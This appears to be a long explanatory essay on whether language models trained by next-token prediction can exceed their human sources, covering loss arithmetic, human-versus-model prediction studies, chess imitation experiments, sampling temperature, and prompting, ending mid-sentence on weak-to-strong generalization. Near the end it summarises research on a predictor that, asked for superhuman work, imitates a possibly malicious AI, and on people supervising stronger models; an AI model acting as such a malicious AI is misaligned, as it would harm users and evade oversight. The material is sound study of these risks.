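A superhuman skill can lower the loss and still be worth almost nothing in training. Suppose that one token in a million on the internet is a digit of a prime factor, and that only real factoring could predict it. A model that cannot factor gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, on that token. A model that factors perfectly has a loss of zero there. Over all tokens the difference is:

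2.3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0000023 nats per token.

Perfect factoring would break much of the encryption on the internet, but it lowers the average loss by only about 2.3 millionths of a nat. The estimate that put Kimi-K2-Base 0.045 bits per byte above the entropy floor is equivalent to a gap of about 0.12 nats per token, if a token is four characters long. Perfect factoring would close about one fifty-thousandth of that gap.

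None of the models used to fit the curve can factor large numbers, so the estimated floor would be calculated as if these digits were random. The true floor would be 2.3 millionths lower.

Even if only one in a million of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 were such a digit, the network would have 15 million of them to practice on, and each would affect its weights as much as any other token with the same loss. This practice wouldn't teach the network to factor, because half of a factoring method predicts the digits no better than no method at all, and factoring a 600-digit number takes far more calculation than the network does in a single pass.

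A model with limited resources will reduce its loss in easier ways than by learning to factor. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, for example, and a model that learns this cuts its loss on the last digit of a factor from 2.3 nats to 1.4 without factoring anything. So Kulveit's point about limited resources is the right guide to what models learn. A skill has to reduce the loss enough to justify the part of the network it uses, and it has to be learnable in steps that each help. Forecasting experiments meets both conditions much better than factoring does, since even a partial understanding of chemistry improves the guesses.

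### The last sliver of loss

The same arithmetic supports a nearly opposite worry. Perhaps prediction does reward superhuman ability, but models gain the abilities people most want only when the loss is very close to the entropy floor. Developers could then lower the loss at the expected rate for years without ever producing those abilities.

They might not even be able to measure how much was missing. If the losses on individual tokens vary around their average by about 2 nats, they would need a test text of about 3 trillion tokens to estimate that average to within 2.3 millionths of a nat. One page of problems is enough to test directly for a suspected skill, but they would have to know which skill to look for.

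The worry is partly right, because the loss weights every token equally, while people care more about some tokens than others. A commenter who signs as Ward A gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing a model would ask for the next word, the country, but the loss counts "rainy" after "It was a" just as heavily. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on careful reasoning, and a better model raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The gain is 1.5 nats on that token but only 0.0015 on the average, about one percent of the gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the estimated floor. A large improvement in what people care about would therefore hardly show in the published figure.

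But models don't necessarily learn a skill last just because it makes little difference to the loss. Sentences naming the capital of Kenya are a minute share of all text, yet models learned such facts early because they take up little room in the network. Ward A concluded, hopefully, that although training never singled out the answers to maths tests or the plots of long stories, GPT-4 came to rival people at many of the things they care about. That counts against the extreme form of the worry, that models learn nearly everything of value at the very end.

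It is not evidence against a milder form, in which models learn some abilities late. GPT-4's weakness on programming problems with many dependent steps is the kind of gap we would expect under that form. Developers can get around such gaps with reinforcement learning, because they can reward a rare skill directly even if little text depends on it.

### People and models at the same guessing game

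If predicting text takes more than one person's skill, people should be bad at it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) disputes what was for some years the usual belief, that people predict text better than language models do. A 2020 presentation on GPT-3 had given people a perplexity of about 12 against the model's 20.5, where lower is better. The paper traced the figure of 12 to a study in which people had only rated how human various sentences sounded. The study's researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings given to weak models and extended it far beyond them.

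Shlegeris and colleagues, several of them from the AI safety group Redwood Research, then had people play Shannon's game. They recruited 60 players from their own staff and advisers and from a Facebook group, and paid them 30 dollars an hour. Each player had one guess per token on a passage of web text, and together they made 18,530 guesses:

| | Right guesses |
|---|---|
| All 60 players | 29% |
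| The 38 players who gave at least 50 answers | 30% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people each spent around five hours guessing more than 500 tokens, and they scored between 26 and 32 percent. An earlier study found a similar gap on a podcast transcript, where 50 people combined got 28 percent right and GPT-2 got 36 percent.

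Part of the gap may come from the way models divide text. The players had not studied the tokens, some of which are odd fragments of words. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. They largely ruled out memorisation as an explanation, since comparable models did about equally well on text from inside and outside their training set.

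Guessing the likeliest token is not quite the task that models train on, so a second experiment estimated the players' perplexity. No one can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The researchers instead showed 54 people a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and the other generated by the small model GPT-2-small, and asked how likely it was that a given one was real. Such answers give ratios, and ratios are enough to recover a probability:

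probability of the real token = 1 ÷ (sum, over all tokens, of how likely each is compared with the real one).

Suppose the real word is "tea", and a player thinks "coffee" is half as likely as "tea", "cocoa" a quarter as likely, and everything else together another quarter. Counting "tea" as 1, these add up to 2, so the player's probability for "tea" is one half. The player doesn't have to judge every token, because the sum can be estimated from a sample of the likelier ones, with a correction for how the sample was drawn.

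By this measure, too, people did worse than small GPT-2 models. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because it covers 120 passages, treats all the players as sharing one set of probabilities, and includes players who found the scoring confusing. People are also bad at stating probabilities, which the scoring heavily penalizes. The researchers conclude only that human perplexity is high and don't settle on a number.

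These results are old, and the gap is more striking because the models were tiny by current standards. The results rule out the simplest version of the Task claim, in which one ordinary person's skill is enough to predict text as well as possible. They don't rule out the stronger version, because none of the players was an expert on the passage. Shlegeris and colleagues think web text may contain a wider range of knowledge than a person can remember. Kulveit similarly calls GPT-4 superhuman in width, and suspects that humanity would do much better if every person studied one other person closely and predicted only that person's words.

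In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, dxu and habryka discuss whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output mirrored what people write. Habryka strongly predicts "many vastly superhuman capabilities", such as remembering more facts than anyone alive, predicting the next token better, and writing code faster. These are all advantages in breadth or speed, and the guessing game is evidence for the same kind of advantage.

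The game also shows that loss is only loosely connected to writing ability. People write far more coherently than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that no reader would notice. This is the best evidence for the worry about the last sliver of loss, because even after GPT-2 had passed people at prediction, the difference between its rambling and competent prose lay in the part of the loss it had not yet removed.

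### Forecasting experiments and the news

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues compared language models with human experts at predicting research results in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). Their test, BrainBench, pairs the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with an altered copy that reports different findings but still reads coherently. The task is to pick the real one. The language models averaged 81 percent and the 171 human experts averaged 63 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

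The models answered purely by prediction. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice. Base models did better at this than versions tuned for conversation, so the skill came from pretraining. The models also did worse when given only the sentences containing the results, which suggests that they had been using the background and methods.

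BrainBench is direct evidence that predicting text can build a skill beyond that of individual specialists, even in the specialists' own field. But the task is to choose between two stated findings, which is much easier than naming the result in advance. The altered versions might also contain subtle signs of the alteration. The models' advantage may also come from breadth again, because they had read far more neuroscience than any neuroscientist.

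The evidence on predicting news comes from people with a commercial interest in it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting the founder of a forecasting company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. He also reports that another founder's system was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. These products also use much more than a base model, including up-to-date information and further training. Such profits would show that systems built on text can forecast better than people, but not how much of that skill came from next-token prediction.

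Alexander says he will concede that he was wrong if AI forecasters are not far better than the best human ones within a year or two. AGI Friday gives no more than a 15 percent chance to his prediction that they will soon be wildly superhuman.

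## Can a faithful imitator outperform its sources?

According to the Output claim, an imitator's work will be no better than its sources', even if prediction rewards more skill than any writer has. Chess is a convenient test because people and programs both have ratings and a strong engine can grade every move. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a precise version of the claim, then trained chess models to see whether lowering the temperature would let them outperform their sources.

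### The proof for temperature 1

In the proof, an expert is anyone who supplied training data, however weak. Each expert answers a question by choosing among the possible answers with certain probabilities. In chess, the question is a position and the answer is a move. If expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x), the mixture of k experts is their plain average:

f(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] ÷ k.

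A reward is a number that measures how good an answer is, such as 1 for the best move in a position and 0 for any other. An expert's score, R(f_i), is the average reward of its answers over a set of test questions. The imitator outperforms its sources if it scores higher than the best single expert, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence.

The proof takes four steps:

1. A random expert answers each training question, so each answer turns up in the data exactly as often as the mixture gives it.
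2. The imitator has unlimited data and can represent any probabilities, so it reaches the entropy floor, where its probabilities are identical to the mixture's.
3. The expected reward on a question is the probability of each answer times its reward, added up. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their rewards, and R(imitator) = [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] ÷ k.
4. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so at least one expert scores as well as the imitator or better.

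If three chess players find the best move 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time, an imitator trained on equal numbers of their moves finds it 50 percent of the time at temperature 1, which is worse than the best player. The imitator matches the best player only when all the players are equally good.

### When specialists do most of the writing

The proof assumes that all the experts face the same questions, that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the training data cover every test question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator might outperform its sources, even at temperature 1, if some experts were more likely to have answered certain questions, but they leave that case to later work.

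Real text is full of such weighting, because lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up from the same group, worked out what has to be true for two experts, a and b. The imitator can outperform both at temperature 1 only if the following product is positive on average over the test questions:

(reward of a − reward of b) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text).

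In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who wrote more about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 30 percent of medical ones, a doctor does the reverse, and the test has equal numbers of both:

| | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Doctor | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Imitator, each writes half of the text on both subjects | 60% | 60% | 60% |
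| Imitator, the specialist writes four-fifths of the text on each | 78% | 78% | 78% |

When each subject's specialist writes four-fifths of the answers on it, the imitator beats both people without any change of temperature. It is still no better than the text it read, in which 78 percent of the answers are correct. The arithmetic behind the Output claim therefore limits the imitator to the accuracy of the text, but the imitator can still outperform every one of its writers if they mostly wrote about what they knew.

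Cunningham calls this effect specialization and warns that it can also lower an imitator's score. The people who write the most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, for example, may know the least about them. If the doctor wrote four-fifths of the legal text and the lawyer four-fifths of the medical text, the imitator would score 42 percent, well below either of them.

### Low temperature as a vote

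Near temperature 0, the imitator always gives the answer with the highest probability in the mixture. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a beginner, Ben, playing chess in front of an auditorium of players rated 1000, who are weak but know the game. Before each move they all shout suggestions, and Ben plays the loudest one. Any one player may overlook an attack on his queen, but if most notice it, Ben never loses the queen that way.

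How much he gains depends on how the audience's mistakes are distributed. Suppose first that the three players from before find the best move 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time in every position, and their mistakes are spread evenly over ten other moves. The mixture gives the best move a probability of 0.5 and each mistake 0.05. At temperature 0.5, which squares the ratios between probabilities, the imitator finds the best move 91 percent of the time, and near temperature 0 it almost always does.

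Suppose the players' overall scores stay the same, but half of all positions contain a trap, a tempting move that loses. In ordinary positions the players find the best move 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. In the traps they find it 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and otherwise they all play the tempting move. That move has a probability of 0.8 in the mixture, so near temperature 0 the imitator plays it in every trap.

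| | Best player | Imitator at temperature 1 | Imitator near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| A shared mistake in half of the positions | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The vote does worse on the traps than the weakest player, who avoided one in ten of them. The imitator gets every ordinary position right and every trap wrong, so overall it is no better than at temperature 1.

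This effect is usually called "majority vote", but the name is slightly misleading because the imitator adds up probabilities rather than counting each expert's favourite move. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with two experts who usually err in opposite directions. Suppose one plays a bad move on the left 55 percent of the time, the other plays a bad move on the right 55 percent of the time, and both otherwise play the good move. If each expert voted for its favourite move, the good move would get no votes. Averaging their probabilities gives the good move 0.45 and each bad move 0.275, so the imitator always plays the good move.

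Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator outperforms its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving its most likely answer would outperform that source. They also prove that this happens when the source is a single expert who plays perfectly except for random slips, and when the sources are a group whose members are each perfect on their own part of the subject and guess at random elsewhere. These two proofs assume scattered errors, so they don't cover traps, where errors concentrate on the same wrong answer.

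### ChessFormer

Chess researchers had seen the effect before anyone proved it. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, describe nine networks trained to predict the moves of players at nine rating levels on the chess site Lichess. Every network played better than the people it had learned from. The researchers compare playing against one to playing a committee, whose members tend to average out one another's odd mistakes. Zhang and Malach say their work began with the weakest of these networks, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently reached about 1500.

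Zhang and colleagues then tested this directly. They started with about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained separate models, called ChessFormers, on games between players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in written game records. The models were never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

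To rate a model, the researchers played it against the chess engine Stockfish for 100 games at each of three strength settings, which they had already rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

At temperature 0.001, the ChessFormer models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model limited to 1000 was roughly 450 points stronger than the best players in its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93 percent against them in the usual rating formula. It had this lead only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform its sources at any temperature.

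To see where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the ChessFormer limited to 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 and, for each of its moves, drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move. The lower temperature raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that a vote mostly removes occasional blunders and makes little difference to routine moves. The model's choice matched Stockfish's first choice 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent at temperature 1. Many positions have several good moves, so the other 70 percent were not all mistakes, but the vote was still far from always finding the best move.

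The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact ratings. The players' ratings come from games against other people, while the models' come from games against an engine, and the two kinds of rating can differ widely. One network had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). If the same gap applied to ChessFormer, its rating would be too low, which would make the result stronger. The Maia networks are also independent evidence, since they differ in design and in how they learn from games.

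### Why the strongest players taught it nothing extra

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 can be thought of as a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Most of the errors that hold back a 1500 player are shared by other 1500 players, so a vote cannot remove them.

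They tested this by measuring how much players disagree. For each of the three rating limits, they took a million games and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per limit. They then computed the entropy of the moves people chose, which is higher when the choices are more spread out. Entropy was highest for the data limited to 1000, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500, as the explanation predicts.

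This is fairly weak support. There are only three data sets, and after about move 16 nearly every position in a chess game is unique, so the measurement mostly covers openings and endings. Low entropy also shows only that players agree, not whether they agree on good moves or bad ones.

The Maia networks give more direct evidence that people share mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact blunder more than a quarter of the time, which would be impossible if blunders were random. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, which the nine networks predict people stop playing at a rating of about 1500. A vote among players well below that rating could easily choose this move.

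All three ChessFormer models ended up at around 1500, more likely because of the data they learned from than because a network of this size, playing blind, could not get any better. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) played his own chess network against several public ones, 200 games each. The ChessFormer limited to 1500 won only 7 of its games, which put it about 360 rating points behind his network. Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads game records character by character, but without the 1500 limit, was about 170 points behind. This suggests that networks of this kind can play better than the ChessFormer did.

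### Changing the teacher

The proof does not require the experts to be people. If imitation limits a model to roughly the skill of its sources, a stronger source should allow a stronger model, and that is what Ruoss and colleagues found. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, but instead of the moves people had played, they trained on the chess engine Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning with each legal move in every position. The resulting data set, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine more than 8,800 days to compute.

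"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the chess engine Stockfish's estimates of how good each move is. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. Unlike Stockfish, it doesn't search ahead through sequences of moves. Although it learned only by prediction, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level.

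But the network did not beat the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. In a tournament between programs, it scored 2299 and Stockfish scored 2711. Larger networks came closer, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether scaling up further would close the gap. They regard the limit as a safety advantage, because a model trained this way is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle" (the engine that labelled its data). The vote helps little here because an engine that judges positions consistently leaves few scattered mistakes to remove.

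Besides having a different teacher, the ChessBench network is over five times as large as ChessFormer, takes the board position as input, and learned the value of each legal move, not just which move was chosen. In a test of that last difference alone, using networks of 9 million parameters, one that learned the engine's values solved 83 percent of a set of chess puzzles, while one that learned only the engine's chosen moves solved 66 percent. Most of this gap seems to come from the amount of data, because a position has about 30 legal moves to rate but only one chosen move.

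*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it uses one network design for two purposes. The network is unrelated to Zhang's, despite the shared name. Trained on human games, it became the best available predictor of human moves, matching 57 percent of them. Trained on games that the engine Leela had played against itself, it made Leela more than 100 points stronger and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish. Leela also searches ahead, so the network doesn't account for all of its strength.

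An imitator can also fall well short of its sources. Badanin fine-tuned a copy of his network on the online games of the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Its accuracy at predicting Nakamura's moves rose from 54 to 57 percent, but its rating against a weakened Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850. A network that played as well as Nakamura would have easily beaten that opponent. Copying a grandmaster's style is evidently easier than copying the calculation behind the moves.

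A little search can supply some of that calculation. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained only on human games and their results. On its own, Allie could not keep up with opponents rated 2500. When the program also tried out an average of 50 continuations per move, using the network's judgement of who was winning to evaluate them, it played about evenly with those opponents.

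### Voting on words

Unlike chess, most writing has no fixed set of legal moves and no undisputed winner. Follow-up work since 2025 has mostly tested parts of the argument in artificial or narrow settings, where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

In their one language test, Zhang and colleagues asked several pretrained language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures produced more correct answers. This shows that lowering the temperature removes scattered errors from the models' output. The test can't establish whether the models outperformed their sources, because nobody knows how well the writers of the training text would have done.

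Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each believed a mix of true and false claims about it. The experts wrote simple sentences, such as who holds which job, and a small language model, GPT-2, learned from millions of them. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts and made errors independently of the others. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer. If 20 of 100 people name the right city and the other 80 scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right city is by far the most common answer. At temperature 1, the model stayed close to the experts' own level.

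The researchers also tested specialists, as in the lawyer and doctor example but on a larger scale. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew only a few of them well. Even when each expert knew just 1 percent of all the facts, a model trained on text from enough experts came close to a perfect score, provided that the experts wrote mostly about the areas they knew. The more they wrote about other areas, the worse the model did.

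Simulated experts make independent errors because researchers program them to. People learn from the same textbooks and repeat the same myths, so the main question for real text is how many mistakes they share. I know of no direct measurement of this across the writers of a training set, but there is plenty of evidence about shared mistakes among language models trained on overlapping text.

 

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? A Reliability Benchmark for the Colombian Legal System* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98 percent of them, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. This vote was among models and not among the writers behind one model, but it failed for the same reason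 that the imitator fell into every trap, which is that most of the voters made the same mistakes.

A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which is about competition mathematics, puts a number on the loss. If N attempts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 3.3. The paper tried to make the errors less alike by telling each attempt to use a different strategy, and this did not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the more accurate models are, the more their errors agree. That resembles the chess result, where a vote helped weak players far more than strong ones.

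### Voting on whole answers

Low temperature also works on one token at a time, so it can favor a wrong answer even when most sources are right. Suppose 60 percent of the people who name the capital of Switzerland are right, but they split evenly between "Bern", "It's Bern" and "The capital is Bern". The other 40 percent all write "Zurich". The most likely first word is then "Zurich", so a model near temperature 0 gets the question wrong.

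One remedy is to draw many complete answers and take the most common one, ignoring differences in wording. According to *Model Capability Dominates*, this is the standard method in competition mathematics. It works when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but nearly impossible for essays.

Another remedy is to apply the temperature to the whole answer, raising its probability to a power instead of doing this for each next token. This favours answers that are likely from beginning to end. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) did this with base models and no further training, and matched the reasoning scores of a leading reinforcement learning method, so base models can evidently reason better than sampling at temperature 1 suggests. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) presented a version more than ten times as fast that did about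 as well on mathematics, general questions and code.

Researchers still disagree about how reliable the gain is. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained a base model to match the sharpened probabilities directly. This matched them more closely than earlier sampling methods did, but the improvements were noisy and depended on the model and the task. The researchers concluded that the benefit comes from picking out answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, and that matching the sharpened probabilities exactly adds little. All these studies compare a model with itself or with models trained by other methods, so they don't show how it compares with the people it learned from.

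### Prose without a best answer

Even a perfect vote may not help with an essay or a story. The most likely sentence is the one most writers would have written, which is useful for giving the date of a treaty but a handicap in opening a novel. Lowering the temperature makes unusually good sentences, which are already rare, even rarer.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found that discarding unlikely tokens can leave long texts stuck in loops. The researchers had ten models write to a fixed length under several common rules that discard such tokens. At temperature 1, 96 to 100 percent of the texts looped under five of these rules. Six newer models did better but still looped 56 to 81 percent of the time. Discarding unlikely tokens does help when a task has definite right answers. On LongProc, a benchmark that scores answers by fixed rules, a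 rule that discards unlikely tokens beat sampling from the full probabilities at every temperature tested.

### Answers that no source knew

A vote can only choose among answers that the sources already give. If one player in twenty sees a brilliant sacrifice and the rest play a solid move, sampling at low temperature removes the sacrifice. *Transcendence* warns against overinterpreting its results, which are evidence that a model can remove human errors but not that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

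Abreu and colleagues asked questions that none of their simulated experts could answer. Suppose one expert knows where a fictional person was born, and another knows who runs that town. Neither can say who runs the person's birthplace, but a model trained on text from both might. A language model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts. Its training data also included 80,000 examples of such combined facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. On combinations that crossed between experts, the model got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for guessing from which names tend to occur together. Rewording the training sentences in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37 percent.

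The score rose above 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate step, the name of the town, before answering. Each step is then a question that some expert could have answered, and the model only has to pick the right expert twice.

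## Asking a model for better work than it has read

The prompt affects which answers a model is likely to give, while temperature affects how a program chooses among them. If a model's writing matches the quality of the text that comes before it, a user might get better work than the average of the training text by choosing the right prompt. Some researchers think a user could even get better work than anything in the training text.

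### Ability that stays hidden

Suppose a model has learned to predict weak chess players perfectly. When it continues a game full of blunders, it blunders too, because the players in such games do. It might be able to work out the best move in every position, and might even need to in order to predict how often people miss it, but it would still play like a beginner. An ability that a model has but does not show in its ordinary output is called a latent ability, and because such abilities are possible, ordinary output gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

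*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that networks that had learned chess from written game records played much worse when a game started with random moves. One explanation is that random moves look like the work of bad players, so the networks predicted more bad moves. To test this, the researchers used a probe, a small program that estimates the players' ratings from the network's internal activity. It classified 99.4 percent of the games that started with random moves as low-skill.

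They then found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes strong players' games from weak players', and added it to the network's activity during play. After random openings, this multiplied the larger network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting by 2.6. In normal games, adding the pattern raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 percent. So the change mostly restored skill that the network already had.

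### Telling the model who is writing

A model often has to guess a writer's skill from a few lines, and a label at the top of the text removes the need to guess. Suppose three websites answer medical questions equally often and are right 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. A model that cannot tell which site it is continuing will be right 50 percent of the time at temperature 1. If every training page started with the name of its site, a user could start the prompt with the best site's name and get answers that are right 90 percent of the time. The improvement comes from identifying which source to imitate, not from learning more medicine.

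The chess program Allie works this way. Zhang and colleagues put both players' ratings before each game in its training data, on a scale from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. A user can set Allie's strength by entering a rating. But a high rating doesn't make the program calculate as strong players do, so Allie still needed its search.

Labels can also speed up language model training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address before its text, then left the addresses out at the end of training so the model would also work without them. This made pretraining up to 33 percent faster, and prompting with a suitable address improved the results further.

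Training with labels can make a model worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in models trained on artificial text generated from formal grammars. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up with those trained without them. A likely reason for the difference is that the labels supplied these properties during training, so the models had less practice inferring them from the text.

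### Sutskever's imaginary person

A label can only pick out a source that the model has read. In 2023, Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that you could ask a smart enough network what a person with great "insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. "Maybe such a person doesn't exist," he added, but the network could probably extrapolate how they would behave. Patel asked where it would get that insight, and Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people."

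Sutskever's argument starts from the idea that predicting people well requires understanding what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that understands this can learn how behaviour changes as people become more insightful, then continue the pattern past the most insightful person it has read. Training can't correct errors in this last step, because the training text contains nothing by anyone more insightful than that. He expected extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

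How hard that step is depends on the imaginary person. Perhaps nobody is both a first-rate virologist and a first-rate statistician, but the training text contains both skills and the model only has to combine them. A person with more insight than anyone who has ever written is much harder to imitate. From chess games between players rated 1000 to 2000, a model could work out that a player rated 3000 would rarely blunder. But to play like that player, it would also have to know which moves are blunders, and the trend in the ratings doesn't show that.

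Research on game-playing programs has tested this kind of extrapolation. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a network that learned to predict the actions in recorded games labeled with the score the player went on to earn. A person enters a desired score, and the network predicts the actions that would go with it. Asking for a higher score led to a higher score on every task, and on some, such as Pong, the scores almost exactly matched the requests. On a few Atari games, including Seaquest, asking for more than the best score in the data also worked.

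This does not always work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training does not constrain what such a network does when someone requests a score far above any in its data. Luck is another problem. If a model trained on life stories labelled with each person's final wealth is asked for a life that ends with a hundred million dollars, it might buy lottery tickets, because some of the richest people in its data got rich that way. The survey says more generally that, where chance matters, asking for a high score favours actions that occasionally lead to very high scores over actions that are best on average.

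*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a simple test in which the network struggled to find a good action that was missing from its data. Methods that also used a learned estimate of each action's reward could choose such actions. The networks were small and played games, whereas a large language model has far more varied data to extrapolate from. Still, the results suggest that asking for slightly better work than the data contains is much safer than asking for far better work.

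### Where would such a text come from?

Even a very capable predictor might respond badly to a request for superhuman work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as evidence about how a text came to exist. A good predictor infers the most likely origin and continues the text accordingly. If the prompt describes something that no person could have written, the most likely origin may be a joke, a novel or an AI.

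Suppose there are a thousand web pages titled "A complete cure for the common cold". Of these, 900 advertise quack remedies, 99 are stories and one is genuine. Given only the title, a perfect predictor writes the genuine cure one time in a thousand. Now add a line naming a leading medical journal, which appears on the genuine page and on one in a thousand of the others. The predictor now writes the genuine cure about half the time. But if nobody has found a cure, every page with that line is a fake, so adding it only makes the model write a more convincing fake, even if the model could have worked out a cure.

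Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-3.5. They prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The response was that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report:" before the title, after a research group that works on alignment, the model produced an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just the kind of claim found in such a report. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, so it was not a pure predictor.

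Asking for work from the future did not clearly help either. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that a model asked for a text from 2050 writes what someone today would write while pretending it was 2050. They suggested marking all training text with its true date and web address, so that a future date in a prompt would be more believable.

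Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that a model asked for research beyond human ability may predict what a powerful AI would write, and that this AI might be malicious. Similarly, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from exceptionally strong human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a chess engine by 2022. They therefore think that prompting is safe, at best, up to the level of the most capable group of people one can imagine.

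That limit concerns safety and does not show that a model's ability stops there. They expect that asking for more than a model can do will often draw out its best work, a view close to Sutskever's, but they object that the extra request adds risk without adding ability. Their argument also gives a reason to expect superhuman output in some cases, because a predictor that attributes a text to an AI need not limit the text to a human level.

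### Strong students of weak teachers

Training a model further on examples of a task gives it a much stronger clue to what the user wants than a title does, even if some of the examples are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of training at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This model, the teacher, then labelled new examples and made many mistakes. Next they trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they trained the larger model on correct answers instead, to find the best it could do, which they called its ceiling. The score was the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student recovered:

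gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

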